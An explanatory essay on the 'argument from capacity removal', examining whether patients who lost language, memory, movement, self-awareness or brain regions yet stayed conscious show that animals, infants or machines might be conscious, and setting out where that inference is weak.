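# The argument from capacity removal for consciousness in simpler systems, and its weak points

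## What does the argument from capacity removal say?

People can lose speech, memory, movement or large parts of the brain and apparently go on having experiences. Some philosophers and scientists infer that if a person can lose a capacity and still be conscious, an animal or machine that never had it may be conscious too. Many authors reason this way, but the pattern has no established name, so "argument from capacity removal" is only a description. A capacity here is anything a system can do or has that might matter for consciousness, such as language, memory for past events, self-awareness or a cerebral cortex. A simpler system is an animal, a machine or a part of a brain that lacks several capacities of a typical adult human.

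### From a stroke patient to a rat

Jill Bolte Taylor was a 37-year-old brain scientist at Harvard when a blood vessel burst in the left half of her brain in December 1996. Within four hours she could not walk, talk, read, write or recall anything of her life. She told Fresh Air in *After a Stroke, a Scientist Studies Herself* (2008) that she woke that afternoon with no language. But she could still feel. In *My stroke of insight*, Taylor (2008) describes light that burned "like wildfire", noise so chaotic that she could not pick out a voice, and sensory stimulation that "felt like pure pain". She put these memories into words only later, with a therapist's help, so they are a reconstruction. Even so, few people would say that she felt no pain that afternoon because she had no word for it.

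An injured rat nurses its wound, learns to avoid whatever caused it, and responds to opiates much as people do, but it has never had language. Anyone who holds that the rat therefore cannot be in pain has to explain why Taylor still felt pain after she lost her words. If her pain continued without language, the rat's lack of language is not enough to rule out pain, though the rat may still feel nothing for some other reason.

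The International Association for the Study of Pain has put this inference into its official definition of pain. It used to define pain partly as an experience "described in terms of" tissue damage, which seems to require the ability to speak. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, report that the association dropped the phrase and added a note that a creature, human or not, may be in pain even if it cannot tell anyone. The philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues, whom the association's task force consulted, had objected that the old wording confused being in pain with how others can detect it.

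Pain can be hard to detect even in people who have lost language. In *Experimental pain assessment in patients with poststroke aphasia*, Soares, Panuganti and colleagues (2018) applied weights of 0, 2 and 4.5 pounds to 36 adults who had recently lost language to a stroke, and had nurses score videos of their behaviour on a standard pain checklist. The median scores were 2, 1 and 2, and only the heaviest weight stood out, and only in pairwise comparisons. Nobody would infer that the patients felt no difference between nothing and two pounds. In CARP's *I Can't Talk but I can Feel* (2010), a pain doctor describes a woman who complained after a stroke with some words, sounds and jerks of the body, while her nursing home told the family that the pain was probably all in her head. Once she had recovered enough speech to answer questions, she confirmed that the touch of a soft make-up brush was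 painful, a kind of confirmation that a rat can never give.

### What "conscious" and "necessary" mean

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, which is having experience at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase as its reference point: a system is conscious in this sense if there is "something it is like" to be that system. Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, prefers to define the term by example, following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Sensory experiences, vivid emotions and dreams are conscious, while the release of growth hormone is not. Muehlhauser adds an example from playing basketball as a teenager, when he would twist an ankle and feel the pain only some seconds later, when the play ended. The pain was conscious, but as far as he knows, whatever his nerves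 were doing in the seconds before it was not.

People sometimes use "consciousness" to mean being awake, responding to the surroundings, or self-consciousness, which is a subject's awareness of itself. Here it means that there is something it is like to be the subject. Taylor's case shows why these senses should be kept apart. By her account, she could not recall who she was or find the edges of her own body, so she had lost much of her ordinary self-consciousness as well as her language, yet there was still something it was like to be her.

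A capacity X is *necessary* for consciousness in a class of systems if no member of that class is conscious without X. It is *sufficient*, given stated background conditions, if every system that meets those conditions and has X is conscious. A blood supply to the brain is necessary for consciousness in humans but not sufficient, since people in a coma also have one. Finding one conscious person without X would refute the claim that X is necessary in humans, but it would not prove that any single thing she still has is sufficient by itself.

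Muehlhauser reasonably asks that necessary or sufficient conditions for consciousness be substantive. Information processing is very likely necessary, but even bacteria process information, so the condition excludes almost nothing of interest. Having a human nervous system and describing one's own experience in detail is very likely sufficient, but this condition only covers people whose consciousness nobody doubted.

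### The denial and the two replies

The argument from capacity removal is an answer to people who deny consciousness to some system S on the following grounds:

1. S lacks X.
2. X is necessary for consciousness.
3. So S is not conscious.

The logic is faultless, and over the centuries people have put very different things in the place of X. Followers of Descartes such as Malebranche put reason and a soul there, and concluded that animals could not suffer. The neuroscientist James Rose puts the neocortex there, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Others have proposed language. Carruthers, in *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much*, proposes the ability to have thoughts about one's own mental states, and reasons that if chimpanzees lack it then probably no animal except ourselves is conscious. (The philosopher David Chalmers has turned the pattern into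 a challenge, asking those who deny consciousness to language models to name their X.)

The argument attacks line 2. Its weaker form, the *permissive version*, goes like this:

1. X is probably not necessary for consciousness, since people have lost X and stayed conscious.
2. S lacks X.
3. So the fact that S lacks X does not show that S is not conscious.

The permissive version removes one reason for denying that a system is conscious and leaves every other reason intact. Its conclusion is weak enough to hold even for stones, since their lack of language is not what shows that they feel nothing.

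The argument also applies only to the capacity that the person lost. Carruthers says that the human language faculty has no bearing on who is conscious, so Taylor's stroke doesn't count against his view. She recalls being shocked to find herself alive that afternoon, wanting to escape the noise and light, and reflecting on the state she was in. She seems to have kept the ability that matters to his view. He could accept her whole account and still doubt that the rat feels anything.

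The stronger form, the *remainder version*, tries to get a positive verdict out of the same cases:

1. A human without X was conscious.
2. What remained in that human was therefore enough for consciousness in that human.
3. S has an equivalent of what remained.
4. So S is probably conscious.

Step 2 follows almost directly. If Taylor was conscious, then everything she had that afternoon, taken together, was enough for consciousness. That included an intact right hemisphere, a brainstem, a body, and 37 years of life as a talking adult that had shaped all of them. The argument therefore depends mainly on step 3, the extra premise. To apply the permissive version, we need to know only what S lacks, whereas for the remainder version we need to know what S has and that it matches the human remainder.

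No rat has a human right hemisphere, so "equivalent" has to mean "alike in the respects that matter for consciousness", and anyone making the argument has to specify those respects. Muehlhauser repeats an example from the philosopher Gary Varner that shows why irrelevant similarities don't help. Turkeys and cattle are both warm-blooded, both have limited stereoscopic vision, and humans eat both. Turkeys hatch from eggs, but it does not follow that cattle probably do. Adding hearts, lungs and bones to the list would not help, because none of these similarities bears on how an animal is born. We know that because we have a theory of reproduction, but for consciousness there is no agreed theory from which to work out which similarities matter. Anyone who applies the remainder version to an animal distantly related to humans, as Andrew Barron and Colin Klein do with insects, has to supply at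 least part of such a theory.

In casual use, people conflate the two versions. For example, "People can be conscious without language, so the rat is conscious" skips step 3 and goes straight from the evidence for the permissive version to the conclusion of the remainder version.

### Not required for whom?

The claim that consciousness does not require X can have three strengths:

- **In adult humans:** an adult human can be conscious without X.
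- **In evolved animals:** animals of other species can be conscious without X as well.
- **In any possible system:** no system of any kind, machines included, needs X in order to be conscious.

A human case directly supports only the claim about adult humans. But a single conscious human without X also disproves the universal claim that nothing can be conscious without X. A critic can still make the narrower claim that X is necessary in rats, or in creatures that never had X. Taylor had used language for decades before she lost it, and perhaps using it for so long developed something that survived the stroke and that a rat has never had.

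There can be good reasons for this retreat, though it is sometimes a dodge. Muehlhauser points out that even if certain parts of the cortex turned out to be necessary for consciousness in humans, other animals might be conscious using other structures. He cites a proposal by Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg that consciousness moved from the tectum, the roof of the midbrain, to the enlarging cortex as mammals evolved from reptile-like ancestors. If they are right, a person could lose the tectum and remain conscious but a fish could not, so we could learn nothing about the fish from the human case.

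For machines the gap is even wider, since they share no ancestry with us and their designers can arrange the parts however they like. Taylor's brain had many connections that didn't depend on language, but a machine's components could be designed to pass information to one another only as sentences. Removing language from that machine would end all communication between its components.

The argument from capacity removal differs from Chalmers's *fading qualia* argument, which readers may know from the debate about machine consciousness ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). Mogensen (2025) sets out Chalmers's argument in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. Dave is watching a loud, colourful basketball game. We replace his neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job, until only silicon is left. If the resulting robot has no experience, then Dave's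 experience either vanished at a single swap or faded while he went on sincerely reporting bright shirts and a roaring crowd. Chalmers finds neither believable and concludes that the robot is conscious. Mogensen replies that partway through there may be no fact about whether anyone is having the experience. Whether or not that reply succeeds, the replacement removes no capacity, because the robot can talk, remember and follow the game as well as Dave could. Chalmers's argument concerns what a mind is made of, whereas capacity removal concerns which capacities a mind can lose and still be conscious. A simple silicon machine differs from us in both material and capacities, so anyone arguing that it is conscious would need to address both differences.

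### What three families of theory make necessary

Theories of consciousness disagree about which losses a mind could survive. Three families come up constantly in this debate.

*First-order theories* hold that a suitable representation of the world or the body is enough for consciousness. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye require this representation to be available to the systems that form beliefs and make decisions. A conscious system therefore needs perception and something that can count as believing and choosing, but it doesn't need language or self-awareness. Tye concludes that even some insects are conscious. Muehlhauser suspects that the same requirements would make some webcams conscious, which he thinks Tye does not accept.

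*Higher-order theories* add the requirement that a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state, which few animals may be able to do. The reason for this requirement is that much complex processing in people appears to happen without experience. Carruthers relied on the work of David Milner and Melvyn Goodale, who distinguish a visual pathway that guides the hand as it reaches for a cup from another used for recognition and planning. Both represent the cup, but only the second gives us an experience of it. Carruthers thought this was because we can have thoughts about what the second pathway represents. He defended this view for decades but, as Muehlhauser notes, abandoned it in 2017 for a first-order theory.

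*Global workspace theories*, which go back to the psychologist Bernard Baars, hold that information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once, such as those for memory, reasoning and planning. On these theories, consciousness requires the broadcast. Speech is only one of the systems that could receive it, so a mind could apparently lose speech and still broadcast information to the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of the neurological evidence for a workspace comes from monkeys.

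How strongly Taylor's case supports consciousness in simpler systems depends on one's theory of consciousness. On a first-order theory, there is strong reason to think the rat has an equivalent of what she had left, because it perceives, learns and chooses. On a workspace theory, this depends on whether a rat's brain broadcasts information as hers still did. On a higher-order theory, her case offers hardly any support for consciousness in rats, since she probably never lost the capacity that the theory requires. Challenging that theory would require finding a person who could no longer represent her own mental states but still had experiences.

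## Which mental capacities can people lose and stay conscious?

Taylor's stroke took away several capacities at once. Other patients have lost one capacity with less damage to the rest, and researchers have followed some of them for years. A case is strong evidence against the claim that a capacity is necessary for consciousness in humans only if the capacity was really gone and the person was clearly conscious without it. Many well-known cases meet one of these conditions much better than the other.

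### Language

A man his doctors called Brother John probably comes closest to meeting both. He was 50, belonged to a religious order and answered up to 55 letters a day for its magazine. He had an unusual form of epilepsy, with attacks that took away language and almost nothing else. Lecours and Joanette observed him over five years, both during and between attacks, and describe the case in *Linguistic and other Psychological Aspects of Paroxysmal Aphasia* (1980). The long attacks came 12 to 15 times a year and lasted one to eleven hours. At the worst point he could hardly speak or write, and he could not tell French, his own language, from a foreign one. He kept a transistor radio within reach to check whether he understood speech again.

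Brother John stayed conscious throughout an attack if he fought off the drowsiness at the start. He recognised objects, handled fairly complicated tools and followed instructions he had received earlier. In long attacks he grew dejected and sometimes wept over his isolation. Once his words came back, he could often recall precisely what had happened. He said his inner speech failed along with his outer speech: "I could not tell you more than I could tell myself". Yet on the day he was describing, when one of the doctors drove him to hospital, he somehow knew that someone should have told the janitor he was leaving.

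It is hard to believe that this man felt nothing until his words returned. The main reservation about this case is that he lost language only temporarily, and perhaps not quite completely. The worst phase lasted for only part of an attack, and in the next phase, when much of his speech was jargon, he could still recite long prayers.

Some strokes and infections permanently destroy language. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021) tested two men with global aphasia, a severe loss of both speech and comprehension. S.A. had lived with it for 22 years and P.R. for 14. Neither could name any of 60 pictures aloud. The researchers showed them drawings of events that were either plausible, such as a policeman arresting a criminal, or implausible because the roles were swapped. S.A. judged 91% of them correctly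 and P.R. 85%, compared with 96% for healthy people of similar age. When the men had to judge whether a sentence matched the same drawings, their scores fell to 61% and 46%, compared with 50% for guessing. S.A. also solved all 36 items of a standard non-verbal reasoning test, and P.R. solved 34.

The researchers also scanned 21 healthy adults and found that their language areas became active while they judged the drawings. S.A. and P.R. made the same judgements with most of those areas destroyed. A brain region can therefore take part in a task without being necessary for it, so activity on a brain scan alone cannot establish that a region is necessary.

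*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) collects many similar cases. People with severe aphasia have solved mathematical problems, reasoned about causes, found their way around and worked out what someone else believes. The paper concludes that no form of thought tested so far requires language. It is about thought rather than consciousness, so a sceptic could in principle accept all of it and still deny that the patients have experiences. But it would be very strange if S.A. solved all 36 visual puzzles without consciously seeing any of them.

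Some researchers dispute the evidence that people can think without language. According to *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, patients who have lost the core of language reason poorly, and the "severe" cases in other studies have lost mainly grammar. S.A. and P.R. fit that description, since each could match at least 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture. Such patients may also still talk silently to themselves. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* cites several studies in which inner speech stayed relatively intact after outer speech had broken down. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, Watumull makes the stronger claim that language creates thoughts.

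These objections matter much less for consciousness than for thought, because someone who cannot solve a reasoning puzzle can still be in pain. To defend the claim that consciousness requires language, a critic would have to say that all the conscious patients still had some inner speech and that this kept them conscious. Brother John's case is the best evidence against that, because he remembered being without inner speech.

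Decades of speech may have had lasting effects on Taylor and Brother John, but some deaf children of hearing parents spend years with little or no exposure to any language, signed or spoken. Fedorenko and colleagues report that this deprivation harms the children and delays some kinds of reasoning, yet they can still learn mathematics, follow chains of cause and effect, and learn a great deal about the world. Hardly anyone would say that these children are not conscious until they learn a language.

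### Memory for past events

In March 1985 a herpes infection of the brain left the English musician Clive Wearing with a memory span of seconds and almost no memories of his earlier life. *Prisoner of Consciousness* (Wilson and Wearing, 1995), which his wife, Deborah, co-wrote, describes his amnesia as extremely severe even compared with other reported cases. The neurologist Oliver Sacks retells one of her memories in *The Abyss* (2007). She found her husband holding a chocolate in one palm and covering and uncovering it with his other hand. He could feel that it had not moved, but every time he uncovered it, it looked to him like a new one.

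Wearing kept a diary in which he wrote almost nothing except that he had just woken up. At 2:10 one afternoon he was "properly awake", at 2:14 "finally awake" and at 2:35 "completely awake", and he crossed out earlier entries as false. He told people that he had seen and heard nothing for years and that it was like being dead. He was plainly conscious each time he wrote an entry, and his apparent denials that he had been conscious covered only the moments he could no longer remember.

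His case is about as good as evidence of this kind gets. His amnesia was profound and lasted for decades, and during that time he could hold a conversation and complain about his condition. He had lost more than his memory for events. He had been a scholar of Renaissance music, but when Sacks asked him to name all the composers he knew, he named six.

Wearing kept many of his abilities. He spoke fluently, punned at great speed, played Bach and improvised on it. He greeted his wife with joy several times in one visit, as if she had just arrived. He also learned new things without knowing that he had. He could walk to the kitchen of his care home, for example, but was lost if he stopped to think about the way. And he kept those few seconds of memory, which on a workspace theory may be the part that matters for consciousness, since information has to last long enough for other systems to use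 it. His case shows that a human can be conscious without remembering yesterday or five minutes ago, but it doesn't support the idea that a system with no memory at all could be conscious.

### Movement

In locked-in syndrome, damage to the brainstem paralyzes almost all the muscles, though people can usually still blink and move their eyes up and down. The French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir in this state by blinking one eyelid while an assistant read out letters. The memoir is clear evidence that he was conscious.

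Other patients cannot even blink on request. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes the best-known case, which Adrian Owen and colleagues published in 2006. Five months after a severe head injury, a 23-year-old woman was in a vegetative state, awake at times but showing no sign of awareness. Owen's team put her in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each request produced a distinct pattern of brain activity, much like the patterns in healthy volunteers.

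Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, used functional MRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp) or both to test whether 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centres could follow commands. At the bedside, 241 of them did not respond to any command. Sixty of these 241, about one in four, followed commands in the scanner or on EEG.

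Of the 60 patients counted in the one-in-four figure, just over half had already shown some sign of awareness at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes, so fewer than 30 had seemed completely unconscious. The patients tested were not a random sample, and the proportion who responded ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. But the tests also miss many people. Among 112 patients who could follow commands or speak at the bedside, the tests detected a response in only 43. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient is unaware, and the true proportion could be higher than one in four.

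To pass the test, a patient had to understand a spoken sentence, remember it and keep up a mental task for minutes. These demands make a positive result persuasive, but they also limit what it shows about losing mental capacities. The patients had lost the use of their muscles, but they could still decide to do something and imagine doing it. Some philosophers think that only agents, beings that pursue their own goals, can be conscious. They can accept that these patients were conscious, because the patients were still agents.

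### Self-awareness

At first sight, a man known as R looks like the kind of patient critics of higher-order theories need. Encephalitis damaged his brain in 1980. In *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage*, Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012) estimate that he lost about 90% of his insula, a fold of cortex involved in sensing the state of the body, and about 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner side of the frontal lobes. The infection also destroyed much of the nearby medial prefrontal cortex and left him with severe amnesia. Other researchers had proposed that each of these regions was essential to self-awareness, and one proposal was that the insula was the basis of all human awareness.

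R was self-aware. An experimenter secretly rubbed black eye shadow on his nose, and 15 minutes later R saw it in a mirror, wiped it off and wondered aloud how it had got there. Researchers showed him 32 photographs on two consecutive days, and he recognised himself every time he appeared, even in pictures taken decades after his amnesia began. When they cropped the pictures to the bare face, he recognised himself in only 8 of 16. He could tell how much control he had over a moving box on a screen as well as healthy people could. When an interviewer suggested that his mind was really somebody else's, R laughed and joked about having had a transplant.

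The case is strong evidence against theories that tie self-awareness to those regions. Critics of earlier work on R had pointed to small patches of surviving tissue, including roughly a fifth of the left insula. Philippi and colleagues answered that most of this tissue looked abnormal, and that activity in the healthiest patch did not appear to be coordinated with other regions in the usual way. They also mention a second patient who had lost the entire insula on both sides and was still sentient and self-aware. This sort of damage doesn't necessarily abolish suffering either. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a patient who had lost much of the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala, and who remained emotionally aware of pain.

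But R's case cannot show that consciousness survives without self-awareness, because he remained self-aware despite losing brain tissue. Citing his case against higher-order theories in general is therefore a mistake, although the case does count against versions that place the higher-order representations in the tissue he lost.

R did have one gap in his self-knowledge. He did not know that he could not smell. When blindfolded, he failed to identify a lemon by sniffing it, but once he saw the lemon, he insisted that he could smell it perfectly well. Philippi and colleagues suspect that the sight revived a memory of the scent. The critic needs someone who has a sensation without representing it, but R represented himself as having a sensation that he probably lacked.

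Partial losses of self-awareness are common. Morin (2009), in *Self-awareness deficits following loss of inner speech*, argues from Taylor's memoir that losing her inner speech damaged her self-awareness. But she could still reflect on her state. According to *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, people with damage to the outer part of the prefrontal cortex are often poor at noticing their own mental deficits, which is much less severe than having no access to their own minds. Some people with frontotemporal dementia seem to lose self-awareness altogether, but Philippi and colleagues note that this typically happens late, when the disease has spread through much of the brain. By then nobody can tell which loss causes which effect, or ask patients what they are feeling.

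The evidence is therefore thinnest for the capacity that matters most to higher-order theories. This may be because a person who had entirely lost the ability to represent her own experiences could not tell anyone about them, so doctors would have great difficulty recognising such people, if they exist.

### The prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead, supports planning and the control of attention. Many workspace theorists and some higher-order theorists give it a central role in consciousness. These theorists would have to change their theories if a person without a prefrontal cortex were conscious.

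In 2017 two groups of neuroscientists disagreed in print about whether such people exist. Melanie Boly and colleagues argued that patients remain conscious after surgeons remove large parts of both frontal lobes. They called the evidence that the front of the cortex contributes directly to particular experiences "missing or unclear". Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau replied that the removals were seldom complete and that casual observation can miss real damage to perception. They saw in the same literature an "essential role" for the region. (*Capacity for consciousness under ketamine anaesthesia is selectively associated with activity* quotes both verdicts.)

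Both groups accept that people with severe prefrontal damage can be awake and aware, but they disagree about what survived the damage. *Frontal and parietal lobes play crucial roles* offers the defence that patients may have lost parts of the frontal lobes that have nothing to do with consciousness and kept the few that do. R fits this defence well. He lost all of the right medial prefrontal cortex and much of the left, but his left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the lobe, was intact.

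The defence is reasonable, but if any surviving patch might be enough, hardly any real injury could count against the theory. Its defenders should say in advance which patch matters, so that others can check whether that patch still works in a given patient, as Philippi and colleagues did with R's insula.

The Cogitate consortium brought together supporters of the global workspace theory and of *integrated information theory*. The latter holds that consciousness depends on how tightly a system's parts form a unified whole, and its supporters locate consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex. The two camps agreed beforehand on what each theory predicted. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature* in 2025, reports on 256 people who looked at clearly visible images for varying lengths of time while researchers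 recorded their brain activity, in some cases from inside the skull.

The workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. The second burst was generally missing. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that insensitive equipment cannot explain this, since the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the images appeared. Recordings from part of the frontal cortex, as well as from visual areas, contained information about what people were seeing, but the prefrontal cortex carried only limited information about some features of the images. The rival theory did poorly too, because it required the back of the cortex to stay synchronised, which did not happen. Supporters of the workspace theory have published their own reading of the data.

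The experiment is limited as evidence for the argument from capacity removal because nobody removed anything. Finding information in the frontal cortex does not show that people need it there, just as activity in the language areas did not show that people need those areas to understand a drawing. The missing burst does weaken one reason for thinking that the prefrontal cortex is necessary. A review of recordings from inside the human skull, *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, also finds the results broadly consistent with consciousness having its basis in the sensory cortex, outside the primary sensory areas. But these recordings, too, are of intact regions at work. *Approaching the nature of consciousness through a phenomenal analysis of early vision* suggests that people may manage without the prefrontal cortex when they look at something simple, and recruit part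 of it when the scene is complex or ambiguous.

*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* describes a more direct test planned for monkeys and mice. It includes interfering with the prefrontal cortex and measuring how well a computer can still use activity further back in the brain to work out what the animal is seeing. This will show whether the information survives, but not whether the animal still experiences what it sees, which the animal cannot report.

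### Infants

Newborns cannot talk and have no life story to remember, and most will not recognise themselves in a mirror until they are about 18 months old. Unlike adults who have lost these capacities, newborns never had them, so if newborns are conscious, the lasting effects of years of speech or self-reflection cannot explain why.

Most specialists think newborns are conscious. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) reports 247 replies from people attending two conferences. Seventy-five per cent said that newborns are typically conscious and 9% said that they are not. Eighty-seven per cent credited newborns with sensations and the same share with emotions, but only 24% credited them with conscious thoughts. Forty-nine per cent dated *self*-consciousness to six months or later, so evidently many respondents believe a baby can be conscious for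 months without it. About a fifth of the people registered for the conferences replied, and their opinions are only as reliable as the evidence behind them.

That evidence comes from brains and behaviour. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* notes that connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, form at around 25 weeks of pregnancy, and that fetuses respond to touch and sound. *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness* reports brain scans showing that full-term babies already have key features of the networks that combine information from different senses, although the networks are still far from their adult form.

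Neither finding would persuade a determined sceptic. Researchers treat these circuits as signs of consciousness in babies because they accompany consciousness in adults, but adults with those circuits can usually also talk, remember and think about themselves. Someone who believes that consciousness requires one of these abilities will still count newborns as unconscious, even if they have the circuits. The case of infants therefore persuades mainly people who already find it incredible that a crying newborn feels nothing. Nearly everyone reasonably finds this incredible, but their conviction does not come from the scans.

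It is also unclear how much self-awareness newborns lack. *Self-Unity as Ground Zero of Learning and Development* argues that they already have a basic sense of their own body as a unit, and that they develop an explicit idea of themselves by the second year. If so, evidence from newborns could show at most that consciousness does not require a *concept* of oneself.

### What the patients kept

Everyone in the table below except the newborns kept most of an adult human brain. R, whose injuries were among the most extensive, still had his brainstem, thalamus, most of the back of his cortex, and normal intelligence. Children born without most of the cortex are a separate and harder case. The last column rates how strong the evidence is that a human can be conscious without the capacity.

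| Capacity | Best human case | What remained intact | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Brother John during his attacks; S.A. and P.R. for permanent loss | Perception, non-verbal reasoning and, in S.A. and P.R., many single words | Strong |
| Memory for past events | Clive Wearing | A few seconds of memory, perception, speech, musical skill | Strong, but only for memories older than a few seconds |
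| Movement | Locked-in patients; the 60 patients who followed commands only in a scanner or on EEG | Understanding of speech, attention, the ability to act in imagination | Strong for movement, none for agency |
| Self-awareness | Taylor, whose loss was partial | The ability to reflect on her own state | Weak |
| Insula and anterior cingulate cortex | R | Self-awareness, brainstem, thalamus, most of the back of the cortex | Strong |
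| Prefrontal cortex | Patients with large removals from both frontal lobes | The back of the cortex and usually some prefrontal tissue | Moderate and disputed |
| Language, a remembered past and a concept of oneself, none yet acquired | Newborns | A developing human brain | Moderate: few people doubt that newborns are conscious, but newborns cannot confirm it |

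## How do we know that consciousness remained after the loss?

Nearly all the patients who make the argument convincing gave some kind of report. Brother John described his attacks after his language returned, Wearing wrote in his diary, Bauby communicated by blinking, and R joked with his interviewer. A report here means any sign by which a subject tells others of an experience, including a measured brain response to an instruction. To give one, a person has to notice the experience, remember it long enough to answer, and turn it into a sign others can understand. Reporting therefore uses short-term memory, some monitoring of one's own mind, and often language.

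If we identify conscious people by their reports, everyone we find will be able to monitor their own mind, whether or not consciousness requires it, just as everyone reached by a telephone survey has a telephone. It is easiest to show that consciousness doesn't require a capacity when people can still report without it, as they can without memory for last week or the use of their limbs. Self-awareness and other capacities needed for reporting are the hardest to test. This bias favours theories on which consciousness requires self-monitoring, because even if such a theory were false, we might never confirm a counterexample.

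One way round the difficulty is to wait until the capacity comes back and ask the person then. Another is to judge by something other than report, such as behaviour or brain activity.

### Flow

Healthy people seem to lose their self-awareness temporarily when they are completely absorbed in a task that is hard but within their ability, a state psychologists call *flow*. A climber halfway up a cliff thinks only about the next hold, and at the top she says that she forgot herself entirely but remembers the climb vividly. In *Forgetting ourselves in flow*, Parvizi-Wayne, Sandved-Smith and colleagues (2024) point out that this is puzzling, because people who say they lost self-awareness perform in a way that seems to display agency and skill.

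If we take the climber's case at face value, she was conscious without representing herself as conscious, and she can talk about it an hour later. Critics of higher-order theories could not find such a person among the patients. Some people apply this lesson directly to simpler animals. Tomasik (2014), an essayist who writes about the ethics of suffering, quotes the journalist Brandon Keim, who compares an insect to a climber on a cliff face. Keim is describing the view of the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who thinks that insects do not ponder, but that people don't either when they tie their shoelaces or make love.

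The obvious reply is that the climber still has her capacity for self-reflection. Keim himself writes that her inner voice is "silent yet not absent", and a shout from below would bring it back at once. The theory that Carruthers used to hold required only that a person *can* have thoughts about a mental state for that state to be conscious, and the climber can do so throughout the climb. Her case therefore differs from that of an insect, if the insect lacks this capacity altogether.

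The capacity may even have stayed in use. Tomasik allows that the brain may constantly notice its own states in some wordless way, and a climber judging whether her grip will last another minute is keeping track of something about herself. Flow is good evidence that consciousness does not require explicit thoughts about oneself. But the climber has lost nothing permanently, so we can learn little from her about someone who could never have such thoughts.

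A more radical reply is that the climber was not conscious during the absorbed stretch and that her memory only makes it seem as if she was. On Tomasik's account, people looking back inspect what the brain has stored and build a picture of themselves as aware at the time. The climber might build the same picture even if her brain had stored the information without any experience. People who "remember" events that never took place also picture themselves as conscious during them. The psychologist Susan Blackmore compares the problem to finding out whether a refrigerator light is always on, since it is on every time anyone opens the door.

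Philosophers have debated a similar problem about people who say that their sense of self dissolved, for example under drugs. Lin notes that the main evidence for such states is what people say about them, mostly afterwards. Critics object that nobody can remember an episode as one she lived through unless she was conscious of herself at the time, so these reports must be at least partly wrong. Millière and Newen (2022), in *Selfless Memories*, call this the Memory Challenge and argue that it fails. People construct a memory when they recall it, and according to a summary from Ruhr University Bochum (2022), the self can enter at this stage even if the original experience contained none. Millière and Newen claim only that if selfless episodes occur, people should be able to remember and report them accurately.

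Their argument removes an objection to the reports, but it doesn't show that anyone has ever had a selfless experience. A sceptic about flow could also use it to argue that if recall can insert a self that was not there, it might also be able to insert an experience that was not there.

That is possible, but it would be odd to doubt only the climber's memory. Muehlhauser was absorbed in his basketball game too, and people readily accept his memory that his twisted ankle did not hurt until the play ended. They can't then dismiss the climber's memory of the rock merely because it is a memory. Unless there is a particular reason to think that absorption stops experience, the ordinary reading of flow is the better one.

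### Yudkowsky's doubt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, doubts the ordinary reading. *I Really Don't Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky's Position on Consciousness*, a post by Jemist on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as unsure whether people in "sufficiently unreflective flow-like states" are conscious. He also takes seriously the idea that he is reflective enough to be conscious only when he is wondering whether he is conscious. He writes that simple processes feel like something when they run on top of a "cognitively reflective, self-modely thing". He thinks that chickens are not sentient and would be astonished to learn that newborn babies are, though he would still be very reluctant to cause a baby pain.

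Much of the argument that followed was about what Yudkowsky believes. Jemist took him to mean that self-modelling is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, and gave that theory a probability of about 15%. He complained that Yudkowsky had never explained why self-modelling should matter out of everything that brains do. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that this was a misreading and offered his own account of Yudkowsky's view, which he called "Nate's model of Eliezer".

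This account starts with what causes people to *talk* about consciousness, because we can observe their words even if their concepts are confused. It holds that anyone who worked out the mental procedure behind that talk would find a long list of things a system has to do to be conscious. Recognising oneself in a mirror is a rough sign of at least one of them. Soares compares Yudkowsky's confidence to that of someone who has opened a watch and seen how the gears drive the hands, while everyone else is still debating whether spirits do it.

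If Soares is right about Yudkowsky's view, Yudkowsky would presumably treat the climber's testimony as one more thing people say, which a finished theory has to explain but which need not be true. This position is coherent, but it depends on the list, which by Soares's account Yudkowsky has not published, so nobody else can check whether a chicken or a climber lacks something on it. The method also has the same problem as the telephone survey, because an explanation of why people talk about the redness of red will include whatever talking requires. Soares anticipates this and says that not everything conscious would have to make such claims. But we would need the finished explanation to know which parts of the procedure produce the experience and which produce the talk.

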